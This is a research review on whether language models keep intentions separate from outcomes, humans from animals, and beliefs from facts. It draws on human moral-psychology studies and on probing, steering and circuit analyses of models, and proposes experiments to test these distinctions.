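Language models learn about intentions mostly from what people write about one another, so human judgment is the natural baseline. People separate what someone intended from what happened, though imperfectly.

### How people weigh intentions and outcomes

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) starts with two men, Hal and Peter, who both drive home drunk in the snow and lose control of their cars. Hal hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine in Massachusetts. Peter kills a young girl and faces at least two and a half years in prison. Cushman uses this pair because the two men seem to have behaved equally wrongly, yet it seems unfair to punish them equally.

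Cushman wrote eight situations and independently varied what the agent wanted, what she believed and what happened. In one, Jenny welds a piece of metal her partner is holding. She either wants to burn the partner's hand or doesn't, and either expects the heat to travel down the metal or doesn't. The metal then burns the hand, or the partner happens to let go in time. Some participants rated how wrong Jenny's behaviour was, and others rated how much blame she deserved.

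For wrongness, Jenny's belief explained 62% of the variability in the ratings, her desire 21% and the outcome only 3%. For blame, the figures were 50%, 13% and 22%. The mental states together therefore outweighed the outcome by about 28 to 1 for wrongness and 3 to 1 for blame. If people had a single concept made up of ill will and injury, the two parts should carry the same relative weight in both questions. So in at least one context, judging wrongness, people almost ignore the outcome.

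The blame ratings were close to a simple sum of the three factors. This surprised Cushman, because older theories held that people blame someone only if she both caused the harm and intended it. If people add the factors in this way, a model that gives the careful roofer a little blame may be answering as they do. But *Temporal Dynamics of the Integration of Intention and Outcome* reports that people judge failed attempts more harshly than accidents, so a model that blamed the two roofers equally would differ from them.

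Cushman found that people blame a failed attacker less if the victim then suffers the intended harm from an independent cause than if the victim stays unharmed, which doesn't fit a simple sum of intent and outcome. He explains this with two competing processes. In one, people start from the harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start from the action and examine the state of mind behind it. When something else causes the harm, the first process leads them away from blaming the failed attacker.

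Brain experiments also suggest that people process what someone intended and what happened partly separately. Young et al. (2010), in *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, used magnetic pulses to disturb an area involved in reasoning about other people's minds. Participants then relied less on the actor's mental state and judged failed attempts to cause harm as more permissible. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction*, also changed the role of beliefs in moral judgment, using a weak electric current. However, Leloup, Dongo Miletich and colleagues (2016), in *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, point out that stimulation mainly affects judgments of failed attempts in some studies and of accidents in others. For outcomes, Patil,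 Calò and colleagues (2017), in *The behavioral and neural basis of empathic blame*, found that a network associated with empathy for pain helps to encode the harm done.

### When a bad outcome makes an act look intentional

The outcome of an act also affects what people believe about the agent's state of mind. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, call this "backwards inference". For example, someone who hears that a roofer missed a crack and that a colleague broke a wrist may conclude that the roofer hurried the inspection. *They Should Have Known Better* reports that people often assume negligence when the description of an accident doesn't mention it, and concludes that researchers have often overestimated the direct effect of outcomes. Experiments on models should therefore state how careful the agent was.

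The best-known case of outcomes affecting judgments of intention comes from the philosopher Joshua Knobe's 2003 paper, *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*. In the experiment, people read about a company chairman who approves a programme because it will make money. He knows it will also harm the environment and says he doesn't care. Of the people asked, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme helped the environment instead, and the chairman cared just as little, only 23% said he helped it intentionally, as Knobe later summarised the result.

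The original sample had 78 people, but the Knobe effect has replicated well. *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) tested the two stories on a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. In the harm story, 90.5% called the side effect intentional, compared with 7.5% in the help story.

Philosophers disagree about what explains the asymmetry. Knobe thinks that people's concept of acting intentionally is partly moral. Critics such as Adams and Steadman suggest that respondents infer different things about the chairman's attitudes in each story. Neither explanation requires people to merge intention with outcome, because they can call the harm intentional and still recognise that the chairman's aim was profit. A model that shows the same asymmetry hasn't necessarily merged the two either.

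### What models' answers show

Early comparisons of models with people gave mixed results. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) repeated eight psychological studies with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. The models' answers matched people's more closely in some experiments than in others.

In a more recent study, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 models stories about two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom has drunk heavily, smoked, taken drugs or eaten badly. The stories varied what this patient knew about the risks. On a five-point scale, the models rated the patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 on average, and people rated it at 4.42. When the patient had no access to information about the risks, the models lowered their responsibility ratings more than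 people did.

The models' judgments of responsibility therefore depend on what the patient knew, even when the illness is the same. But a model that merged knowledge and outcome into one quantity would also judge a patient who knew less to be less responsible. To rule that out, the study would have needed patients who knew the risks and stayed healthy, but all of its patients fell ill. The models mostly chose to allocate the kidney at random, while people favoured the patient they considered less responsible. A model's judgment of responsibility may therefore have little influence on its advice.

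In Sauter and Schirmer's *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), most of the 22 models became more willing to break a moral rule when the story stressed the benefits of breaking it. Stressing benefits shifted most models' judgments more than stressing emotions or relationships did, while a survey of 132 people found the largest shift for relationships. Giving too much weight to consequences could be another sign of merging, but this result doesn't show that models confuse what an agent aimed at with what happened afterwards, because the benefits were reasons for acting that were known beforehand.

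Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested intentions more directly in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, as part of a wider test of small changes in wording. They took 30 moral scenarios from earlier studies and changed a word or two to alter the meaning. These four examples show average ratings before and after the change, with negative numbers for immoral acts.

| Change to the scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
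|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Housing a sister's children because she is very unwell → too lenient | 3.40 → 1.90 | 3.89 → 3.77 |
| Closing the elevator door before an elderly neighbour → mosquito could get in | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Breaking → taking a wounded combatant's hand to gain information | −2.30 → −1.16 | −3.94 → −2.59 |

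The beard example is the most relevant because the physical result is the same and only the aim changes. On average, people stopped condemning the act, though they disagreed widely, while GPT-4o-mini condemned it almost as strongly as before. We would expect this from a model that judges the outcome and ignores the aim.

However, the model also hardly reacted when the neighbour became a mosquito, which changes the victim but not the aim. The researchers argue that models generalise to similar sequences of words even when the meaning is different, so in both cases the model may have treated the new sentence much like the familiar one. Failing to register the change in this way wouldn't show that the model lacks a separate concept of intention. The model also reacted slightly more than people did to one change, from breaking a hand to taking it.

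Schröder and colleagues also found clear discrepancies in CENTAUR, a 70-billion-parameter model that its developers fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from psychological experiments. Newer models may handle such changes better. A useful follow-up would be to ask the model what the person with the scissors was trying to do. If it answers correctly and still condemns the shave, it has information about the person's aim but doesn't use it when judging the act.

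### Four motives inside one model

Wu and Shi used probes to look for motives inside Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google. In their main story, a physician, Dr Bauer, learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided. Depending on the version, Dr Bauer tells nobody or reports it to the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a newspaper. The model rated how far Dr Bauer acted from duty, concern for others, self-interest or a wish to harm. To train the probes, they wrote 70 everyday events, each in four versions that differed only in the sentence giving the motive.

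The probe readings and the model's ratings share a scale on which 0 is the level for texts that state the opposite motive and 1 is the level for texts that state the motive itself. When Dr Bauer reported to the compliance office, the reading for intent to harm, the weak internal signal described earlier, was 0.10 and the rating was −0.02, a difference within the margin of error. For the good motives, the model's ratings were higher than the probe readings. The rating for duty was 1.18 and the reading 0.69, while the rating for concern for others was 0.79 and the reading 0.05.

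The model may still have the concept of malice, even though the signal for it was weak. When the story stated that Dr Bauer wanted to harm his colleague, the reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. A sentence that only gave him a reason for resentment raised the reading by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20.

But the probes may not capture everything the model uses. When the story made the two physicians rivals for a position, the model's rating of self-interest rose by 0.50, but the probes' reading rose by only 0.03.

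### Does one shift for two motives mean one concept?

Wu and Shi then steered the model by adding the difference between its activations on texts that state a motive and on texts that state the opposite. They chose the steering strength that brought the model's rating of that motive closest to the human average. The table shows the model's rating minus the human rating, on a six-point scale.

| Steering | Intent to harm | Self-interest | Concern for others |
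|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.70 | −0.89 | +0.53 |
| Towards intent to harm | 0.00 | −0.06 | +0.78 |
| Towards self-interest | −0.05 | 0.00 | +1.15 |

Steering towards either selfishness or malice brought the ratings of both almost exactly to the human level. A merged concept of the two would produce this result, and Wu and Shi conclude that the shifts depended on valence (whether a motive is good or bad) rather than on the specific motive.

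Both shifts from good motives to bad ones raised the rating of concern for others (last column), which complicates this conclusion because they should have lowered it. When Wu and Shi steered towards self-interest, that rating rose by 0.62 points, almost as much as the rating of intent to harm (0.65). When they steered away from either good motive, the ratings of both bad motives fell. Part of the effect may therefore be that the model rates all motives higher or lower. As with the side effects that Mueller and colleagues measured, a change in a second property is weak evidence of merging if a third property changes nearly as much.

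The model also distinguishes self-interest from a wish to harm when it writes freely. Wu and Shi gave it a story about an employee who learns that colleagues have misled customers, and let it complete a sentence about why he acted as he did. When the employee kept quiet, all of the model's completions named self-interest and at most 1% named a wish to harm. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving him a grudge, between 55% and 93% of completions named a wish to harm, depending on what he did. The model hasn't merged the two motives, since it can attribute selfishness without malice.

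The joint shift is easier to explain by the fact that malice and self-interest are both bad motives. Texts about malice differ from texts about a good motive in how bad the person seems as well as in what he wants, so a direction built from that contrast may include both differences. A better test would steer along the difference between malice and self-interest. If this raised one rating and lowered the other, it would show that the model uses the distinction when it gives ratings, not only when it completes sentences.

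We would learn little about the roofers even from a clear answer to this question, because the experiment compares motives and never varies the outcome. The reading for intent to harm did rise to 0.53 when Dr Bauer went to a newspaper, which could harm the colleague more, but that is also a different action, and people rated it as more malicious too.

### The side-effect finding in fine-tuned models

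In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) varied the outcome instead. They gave Llama, Mistral and Gemma models 80 stories like the one about the chairman, half with a harmful side effect and half with a beneficial one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing it will kill babies and not caring. The models rated how intentional each side effect was, from 0 to 10.

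The fine-tuned versions of the three main models rated harmful effects as more intentional than beneficial ones, by 1.60 points (Llama), 1.67 (Mistral) and 3.83 (Gemma). The difference was 3.15 points in a small human sample and 0.06 to 0.51 in the versions without fine-tuning. The researchers infer that fine-tuning introduces the bias or amplifies a latent one.

The small differences in the base models may partly reflect how poorly such models use rating scales. In Wu and Shi's study, the base version of Gemma 4 12B rated texts with opposite motives only about half a point apart, compared with about two and a half points for the instruction-tuned version. So a base model could represent a difference that barely shows in its ratings.

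To locate the bias, Raimondi and colleagues took the hidden state that the base model produced at one layer and let the fine-tuned model continue from there. At the layer where this worked best, it reduced the difference to 0.00 in Llama and Mistral and 0.03 in Gemma. They conclude that the bias is in a small set of middle to late layers.

The experiment supports only the weaker conclusion that the fine-tuned model's later layers don't produce the bias when they start from the base model's hidden state. A hidden state contains the results of all the earlier layers, so the swap effectively replaces the whole first part of the fine-tuned model with the base model. The experiment therefore doesn't show that any single layer or component produces the bias. The researchers also selected the layer with the smallest difference on the same stories they used to measure the reduction, so the reduction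 might be less complete on new stories.

The swap also undid some effects of fine-tuning beyond the side-effect bias. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models avoid common falsehoods, Mistral's score fell from 0.56 to 0.46, close to the base model's 0.43. So the bias may have disappeared because the model became more like its base version in general. A more specific test would swap only the output of individual attention heads, then check whether the model still distinguishes a deliberate killing from an unforeseen death.

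The stories can't test for merging because the agent's attitude is the same in all of them. Every agent foresees the effect and doesn't care about it. A model with a merged concept could judge harmful effects as more intentional, but so could a model with two separate concepts if it takes a bad outcome as evidence about the agent's state of mind.

### Separating intent from warmth

One study, Kwon's *They Infer What You Meant* (2026), varied an intention independently of a property that could be mistaken for it. A person sends the model a message about something they made, such as a birdhouse, intending to get either recognition or criticism. Each message ends with the same text for both intentions, so a probe that reads the hidden state there has to rely on what the model carried over from the earlier text.

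In the harder version, the sender never says what they want. A birthday present for a parent suggests a wish for recognition, while an item for a portfolio suggests a wish for criticism. Probes identified the inferred intention 87 to 95% of the time in six models, compared with 65% for a classifier that only counted words. But the birthday present is also a warmer subject than the portfolio, so the probes might have detected warmth rather than intention.

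Kwon therefore wrote warm and neutral messages for each intention, giving four combinations, as in a two-by-two test of intention and outcome. Probes trained on warm messages identified the intention in neutral ones 63 to 83% of the time, and probes trained on neutral messages identified it in warm ones 75 to 80% of the time. The directions for intention and warmth were close to perpendicular (cosine 0.08 to 0.16). In a balanced set, a merged concept should give nearly the same direction for both, so this is good evidence that these models represent intention and warmth separately. The evidence is stronger for Qwen-3B, where transfer to neutral messages reached 83%, than for Llama-8B, where it was 63%.

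The models didn't always act on what they represented. In the version with stated wishes, a probe identified the sender's intention perfectly in Qwen-3B, but the model still offered unwanted feedback in about a third of its replies to people who wanted recognition. Steering along a direction for intention at a later layer reduced that share to 2%. Similarly, a model could represent that the careful roofer meant no harm and still recommend dismissing her because of the injury.

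### The experiment that would decide it

No one appears to have published an experiment that varies intention and outcome independently and examines a model's internals. Wu and Shi varied the motive but not the outcome, and Raimondi and colleagues varied the side effect but not the agent's attitude. Cushman's scenarios vary both intention and outcome, so researchers could run them through an open model and apply the two-by-two test.

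The decisive comparison is between failed attempts and accidents. In the failed attempt, Jenny wants and expects to burn her partner's hand, but her partner lets go of the metal and isn't burned. In the accident, she neither wants nor expects to injure her partner, but the metal burns her partner's hand. If probes, steering and direct questions ("Did she want to burn the hand?" and "Was the hand burned?") all failed to separate the two cases in several contexts, the best explanation would be that the model merges intention and outcome.

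Most current models would probably answer the direct questions correctly, because Cushman's stories state what Jenny wants and what happens. Correct answers would rule out a complete merger, but they wouldn't show how the models reach their verdicts. Researchers should also ask how wrong Jenny's behaviour was and how much blame she deserves. A model that resembles people should give the outcome much less weight when judging wrongness than when judging blame. If the weights are the same, the model may correctly identify what Jenny intended but combine intention and outcome in the same way for every verdict.

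Cushman's finding about independent causes suggests another test of that mixture. Suppose the saboteur's colleague spots the loose rung and climbs down safely, then slips on ice and breaks a wrist. People would tend to blame the saboteur less than if the colleague had gone home unhurt, but a model that simply adds ill will and injury would assign him more blame.

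## Do models separate human, animal and other agents?

If a colleague breaks someone's wrist, people ask whether he meant to, and they might ask something similar about a dog but not about a falling branch. Such judgments depend on at least four properties: whether something is alive, can feel, can act on purpose and is human. An oak is alive but can't feel, a company can act on purpose but isn't alive, and a dog can feel and act on purpose but isn't human. Researchers often use "animacy" to cover several of these properties, so an experiment on animacy in a language model may not show which of them the model represents.

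### How many dimensions does a mind have?

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, had people compare 13 characters, including an infant, a dog, a robot and God, on 18 mental capacities. Two dimensions explained nearly all the variation in the answers: "experience", which covers capacities such as hunger, pain and joy, and "agency", which covers planning, memory and self-control. People judged God to have much agency but little experience. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) summarises the dog as high in experience and low in agency, and the robot as moderate in agency and low in experience.

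Experience accounted for 88% of the variation and agency for only 8%, but agency correlated strongly with one moral judgment, how much a character deserved punishment for causing a death. The correlation was 0.82 for agency and 0.22 for experience. Judgments of how painful it would be to harm the character correlated more with experience (0.85) than with agency (0.26).

In *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022) had students rate about 40 beings and objects and found only one dimension, running from rocks to adult humans. It explained 80 to 85% of the variation, so their data resemble those of Gray and colleagues more than their conclusion suggests. They also asked about only 11 capacities across four studies, which may be too few to reveal a second dimension.

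Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, object that Gray and colleagues had each participant compare many characters on one capacity, which shows how people think beings differ but not which capacities they think belong together. When Weisman and colleagues instead had each participant judge a single being, such as a beetle or a robot, on 40 capacities, they found three groups. "Body" includes hunger and pain, "heart" includes guilt and self-restraint, and "mind" includes seeing and remembering. They also reproduced Gray and colleagues' two dimensions using the earlier method, so the number of dimensions depends partly on how people are asked. It may also depend on culture, since Willard and McNamara (2019), in *The Minds of God(s) and Humans*, found two dimensions in North America but three in Fiji.

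A language model with a single scale of mind would therefore differ from people according to Gray and colleagues, but resemble them according to Tzelios and colleagues. A model in which one dimension of mind had some influence on the other would also resemble people. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 2,702 participants, in which describing an AI as autonomous made people think it more able to feel, and describing it as sentient made them think it more autonomous. But people still distinguish the two. In a survey by Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, participants gave AI systems low to moderate agency, but rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock.

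### Where animals stand in grammar

Linguists describe animacy as a hierarchy with humans at the top, then animals, then things. In Shona and Sesotho, for example, speakers who join several nouns in a phrase must name people first, then other animate beings, then objects. Zapotec has a separate pronoun form for animals, as in "It (an animal) followed me" (Toosarvandani, 2023). Vihman and Nelson (2019), in *Effects of Animacy in Grammar and Cognition*, conclude that a simple animate–inanimate division cannot account for the range of such effects across languages.

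However, people don't rate humans as more animate than animals. *Embedding derived animacy rankings offer insights into the sources of grammatical animacy* (Li, 2025) cites a study in which dogs, giraffes and squirrels scored above 95 out of 100, while teachers, princes and queens scored around 90. The raters seem to have judged how alive something is, whereas grammatical animacy depends more on how closely it resembles the speaker.

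In many languages, grammar provides little evidence of the difference between people and animals. In *The Cross-linguistic Role of Animacy in Grammar Structures*, Gregorio, Gay and colleagues (2025) labelled nouns in 11 languages as human, animate or inanimate. Human nouns and other animate nouns did not differ significantly in how often they were plural, how early they came in a clause or how often a relative clause described them. Animals are also mentioned less often than people. The English texts contained 3,085 human nouns and 849 other animate nouns, a group that includes plants and spirits as well as animals. But a model can still learn the difference from the content of texts, which describe people doing things that animals don't do, such as testifying in court.

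### A circuit for people and things

Early experiments on animacy in language models mostly compared people with objects. In *When Language Models Fall in Love*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2023) gave ten models stories in which a nurse talks to either a sailor or an oar after a boating accident. The models at first gave the oar a lower probability than the sailor, just as people find it more surprising, but they quickly adapted. By the third mention, people's brain responses no longer distinguished the oar from the sailor, and only the largest models adapted as fully.

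Repetition alone makes a word less surprising, so Hanna and colleagues also used stories about a diamond that sings and eats erasers. At the end, the models found "foolish" a less surprising description of the diamond than "valuable", so they had adjusted to this particular diamond instead of relying on what diamonds are usually like. But in another story, an oar cries, complains of a headache and thanks the nurse, which makes it a person as well as a living thing. *Animate, or Inanimate, That is the Question for Large Language Models* (2024) also compared humans with inanimate objects, because the sharp contrast should produce clearer effects.

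Punzo and colleagues looked for the internal mechanism behind this behaviour in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. They used the template "The [patient] was [verb] by the" and changed only the verb. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" suggests a person, while "The bridge was flooded by the" suggests a thing. They filtered out implausible sentences and words that the models split into several tokens, which left 9,532 pairs that suited all four models. For each sentence, they took the model's average score for about 400 to 450 person nouns and subtracted its average for a similar number of inanimate nouns.

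They then searched for a circuit, a set of components and connections that is enough to produce the behaviour. They ran each model on the "flooded" sentence while patching in the circuit's activity from the "inspected" sentence. If $m$ is the score just described, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$F = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{flooded}}}{m_{\text{inspected}} - m_{\text{flooded}}},$$

which is 1 if the circuit restores the whole difference. Qwen's circuit reached 85% faithfulness with 1.74% of the model's connections, while the other models needed 7 to 13%. Removing just the 20 most important connections reduced faithfulness to below 0.1 in every model. No other group of 20 that the researchers tried reduced it below 0.58.

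These circuits explain only the cases the models got right, because Punzo and colleagues kept a pair only if the score was positive for the first sentence and negative for the second. Between 45 and 50% of pairs met this condition, compared with 25% by chance. The test is demanding because the average includes many nouns that don't fit the sentence, so a model could fail it while still ranking the most likely nouns correctly.

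The circuits transferred unevenly to related tasks. The table shows the range of accuracy across the four models.

| Task | Whole model | Original circuit |
|---|---|---|
| New sentences, same nouns | 84–92% | 33–95% |
| Same sentences, names instead of common nouns | 100% | 69–89% |
| New sentences and names | 84–94% | 5–52% |

When both the sentences and the expected words changed, the circuits mostly failed at a task that the whole models could still do. So the models seem to use more than one mechanism even for people and things. Punzo and colleagues also found new circuits for the task with names, and these shared about 40 to 70% of their connections with the original circuits.

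Other animacy tasks may depend on different components. The most important parts of these circuits were mainly blocks of neurons, but Punzo and colleagues cite work by Yue Li, Yan Cong and Elaine Francis that found attention heads through which animacy affects GPT-2's choice between active and passive sentences.

### Person, agent or living thing?

All the animate nouns were words for persons, so the circuit could be tracking persons, intentional agents, beings that feel or living things. The models' initial representations of the verbs also separate "inspected" from "flooded" before any layer has processed the sentence, so part of the circuit may only carry information about the kind of cause each verb usually has.

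Sentences that call for other kinds of noun could distinguish these possibilities. In the table below, "yes" means that if the circuit tracks the property at the top of the column, it should help the model predict the noun.

| Sentence and likely noun | Person | Acts on purpose | Can feel | Alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hiker was examined by the (doctor) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The hiker was bitten by the (wolf) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
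| The merger was approved by the (committee) | No | Yes | No | No |
| The path was shaded by the (oak) | No | No | No | Yes |
| The path was flooded by the (storm) | No | No | No | No |

A researcher could build such a test by putting nouns from Gregorio and colleagues' data into Punzo and colleagues' template. Punzo and colleagues describe the data as having five levels: humans, imaginary beings, animals, plants and bacteria, and inanimate things. They decided against using the data because it contains no minimal pairs. Clear cases such as wolves would be the best place to start, because the middle of the scale is hard to label. Native speakers checked the labels that Gregorio and colleagues' classifier gave to new text. Its accuracy for non-human animate nouns ranged from 38% in Dutch to 88% in Japanese, while its accuracy for human nouns was at least 79% in every language.

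If the same circuit helped with both the doctor and the wolf, that might only mean that the model has a broader category of animate beings, as linguists do. To test for a merger, the researcher would also have to compare "examined" directly with "bitten". A model that reliably predicts doctors after "examined" and wolves after "bitten" hasn't merged people with animals, and most current models could probably do this.

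### Animals and people in models

There is little evidence about how models represent animals compared with people. The closest study, by Li, used two older models, BERT and GPT-2. Li computed an animacy direction by subtracting the average representation of object words from the average for animal words, then scored other words along it. Animals ranked above people, and people above objects, in every layer of BERT. The order was the same in all but the last layer of GPT-2, though the difference between animals and people was statistically significant in only four of its 12 layers. Li concludes that the models' ranking agrees with human ratings of animacy.

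However, this order could result from the way Li defined the direction. Let $a$, $h$ and $o$ be the average representations of animals, humans and objects, and suppose that each is at distance 1 from the other two, like the corners of an equilateral triangle. Nothing in this arrangement ranks one group above another. If objects score 0 on the direction from objects to animals, then animals score 1 and humans score

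$$\frac{(h-o)\cdot(a-o)}{\lVert a-o\rVert} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

If Li had instead subtracted objects from humans, humans would score 1 and animals 1/2. The result still suggests that the models represent the two groups differently, since identical averages would have the same score. But the difference could come from the settings where the words appear, such as farms and offices. The study also didn't test whether this difference affects the models' output.

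Models' answers to moral questions also show that they distinguish people from animals. Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, gave seven models dilemmas in which two boats are sinking and only one can be rescued. The models chose to save one human over several animals more often than people did. But when a scenario described a human and an animal as equally capable, the models showed no preference for the human, and they tended to favour the animal when it was more capable. Most people would still save the human in such cases.

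The models may give these answers because they merge being human with having advanced mental abilities. But a philosopher who understands the difference would give the same answers if they thought species was morally irrelevant. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that models may give weight to mental capacity rather than species. They also assume that the models' training data included the published surveys used in the study.

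No one appears to have tested whether a current model has separate internal representations of agency and experience. Researchers have begun to give models surveys about minds. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) asked three small models each question 100 times. Surveys alone would have the problem Weisman and colleagues identified, that the structure of the answers may depend on how the researcher asks the questions. A test of internal representations should include dogs and companies, because a dog has much experience and little agency, and a company has the reverse.

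A researcher could steer a model towards the ability to feel, then ask it about a dog and a company that have each injured someone. If the model separates agency from experience, as Gray and colleagues' participants did, steering should make its answers more opposed to harming either of them but hardly change its answers about how much punishment they deserve. If both sets of answers changed equally, and much more than its answers to unrelated questions, the model might have only a single scale of mind, which is what Tzelios and colleagues would say of people.

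## Do models separate believing, knowing and being true?

When the careful roofer sent her colleague up the ladder, she believed it was sound. It was cracked, so her belief was false, and she can't have known it was sound because people can't know falsehoods. Knowing also takes more than being right, since someone who correctly guesses that a ladder is cracked doesn't know it. A model that treated "she believed the ladder was sound" as equivalent to "the ladder was sound" could not make sense of an honest mistake.

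### Users who are wrong

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) reported that models often fail to acknowledge a user's belief when it is false. Its benchmark, KaBLE, contains 13 tasks built from 1,000 statements, half of them true and half false. In one task, a user writes "I believe that p" and asks "Do I believe that p?", where p is one of the statements. The right answer is yes whether or not p is true. The 15 models tested answered correctly 92.1% of the time when p was true, but only 54.4% when it was false. When the false belief belonged to a third person, accuracy was 80.7%.

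The published version covered 24 models. According to Nature Asia's press release, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. These models are now old, so the pattern is more informative than the scores. When the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that p", the newer models' accuracy fell by only 1.6% if the belief was false. A model with a single concept for "someone believes p" and "p is true" should have had as much trouble with Mary's false beliefs as with the user's.

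According to the release, the models corrected the user instead of acknowledging the belief. Suzgun and colleagues suggested that training for factual accuracy might be the cause. An assistant has more reason to correct the person it is talking to than someone else, such as Mary.

### Eighteen ways to state a belief

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) repeated the task with 18 expressions in place of "believe". They gave ten open-weight models all 1,000 statements with each expression and measured how much more accurate the models were on true claims than on false ones. The gap was 28 percentage points for "believe", 50 for "vaguely remember" and 49 for "am certain". For "seriously doubt" it was −14, so the models were more accurate when the claim was false.

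The reversal fits a habit of correcting people. If a user seriously doubts something true, a model that checks the claim will be inclined to answer "No". But a model with a merged concept, which equated doubting a claim with the claim being false, would also answer "No".

The size of the gap is harder to explain by merging. When users said they were 80% confident of a false claim, the five largest models acknowledged this at least 73% of the time. When users said they were 100% confident, accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points, while accuracy on true claims changed by less than 5. If the models could respond only to whether the claim was true, the user's confidence shouldn't have mattered.

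Some of the apparent errors may not be errors. Strictly speaking, people can't remember that something happened if it didn't, just as they can't know that it happened. A model that answers "No" to "Do I vaguely remember that p?" when p is false may be applying this rule, although the benchmark counts the answer as wrong.

Nguyen and Salim also told the models whether to check the facts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on false claims.

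| Expression | No instruction | Must check facts | Must not check facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose, am certain (average) | 48.3 | 37.2 | 80.7 |
| Vaguely remember | 33.4 | 25.0 | 62.0 |
| Am 80% confident | 57.0 | 36.0 | 81.5 |
| Seriously doubt | 69.1 | 61.2 | 80.6 |

One added instruction removed much of the problem, which suggests that the models had been answering a different question from the one they were asked. Their written reasoning also suggests this, since accuracy on false claims was 25.1% when the reasoning mainly checked the facts and 75.8% when it didn't.

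Nguyen and Salim intervened more directly, by reducing the models' attention to the claim while they answered. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on users' false beliefs rose from 59 to 71%, while accuracy at recognising the same claims as false fell only from 83 to 80%. The model therefore hadn't just become more likely to say yes. The other models improved little or inconsistently.

A teacher who hears a pupil say "I believe seven eights are 54" may reply "No, 56" without doubting that the pupil believes it. Similarly, a model that seems to confuse belief with truth may be answering a question about the fact instead of the belief. To show that the model merges the two concepts, a researcher first has to check whether it misread the question, and then whether it still fails to separate them when the question is clear.

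Correct answers also need checking, because the answer in this task is always yes and a model can find it by noticing that the question repeats the user's words. Nguyen and Salim suggest adding questions such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?", on which this shortcut would fail.

### What John thinks and where he looks

Psychologists avoid the shortcut with stories that leave the belief unstated. In a typical false-belief task, John puts a book in a box and someone moves it to a basket, either in front of him or while he is away. The reader then completes the sentence "John thinks the book is in the". To answer correctly, the reader has to work out what John saw.

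In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave 192 such passages to 41 open-weight models and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two locations. Only 14 models responded reliably to whether John had seen the move. The best models were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people, and larger models generally did better. Most of the models were small, and none was state of the art. In the false-belief tasks of *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), GPT-5 scored higher than people, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not differ significantly from them.

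Half of Trott and colleagues' passages ended with "John looks for the book in the", while the other half used "thinks". Both people and models were more likely to choose the original location, where the book no longer was, when the sentence used "thinks". This is probably because speakers often use "thinks" when they doubt what follows, as in "John thinks it's Tuesday", which suggests that it isn't. The size of the effect in people was close to the middle of the range for the models.

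So the choice of verb can make people attribute a false belief, even though they know the difference between belief and reality. The same bias in a model isn't evidence that it fails to separate the two.

These stories don't test knowledge, and neither does asking users what they believe. A simple test would compare "The roofer thought the rung was sound" with "The roofer knew the rung was sound", asking after each whether the rung was sound. Only the second sentence implies that it was, so a model that gave the same answer to both would be failing to separate knowing from believing, at least in that context.

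### A shared place for the answer

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, investigated how Qwen, Mistral and OLMo models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters keep a character's belief apart from reality. In a typical prompt, Anna believes a cup is blue but it is really red. The prompt ends with either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is", and the models usually completed both correctly.

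Steele and colleagues searched for a small group of directions that control the answer about Anna. When they replaced the activity along these directions with activity from a prompt with another colour, the model gave that colour as Anna's belief. The same replacement was 87 to 95% as effective at changing the answer about the real cup. From this result alone, a researcher could easily conclude that the models merge belief and reality.

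Another group of directions, at the last word of the question, determines which colour the model reports. The researchers patched in the values of these directions from a prompt about someone's belief about a different object, in a different colour. When asked a question it would normally answer with the cup's real colour, the model now gave the colour Anna believed the cup to be. It never gave the other object's colour, so the patch had switched the model from reporting the real colour to reporting Anna's belief, without supplying a new colour.

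A separate group of directions switched answers from belief to reality. Using either group in place of the other had at most 28% of the normal effect. In OLMo, removing the belief directions reduced correct answers about Anna from 96% to 0%, and removing the reality directions reduced correct answers about the cup from 100% to 2%.

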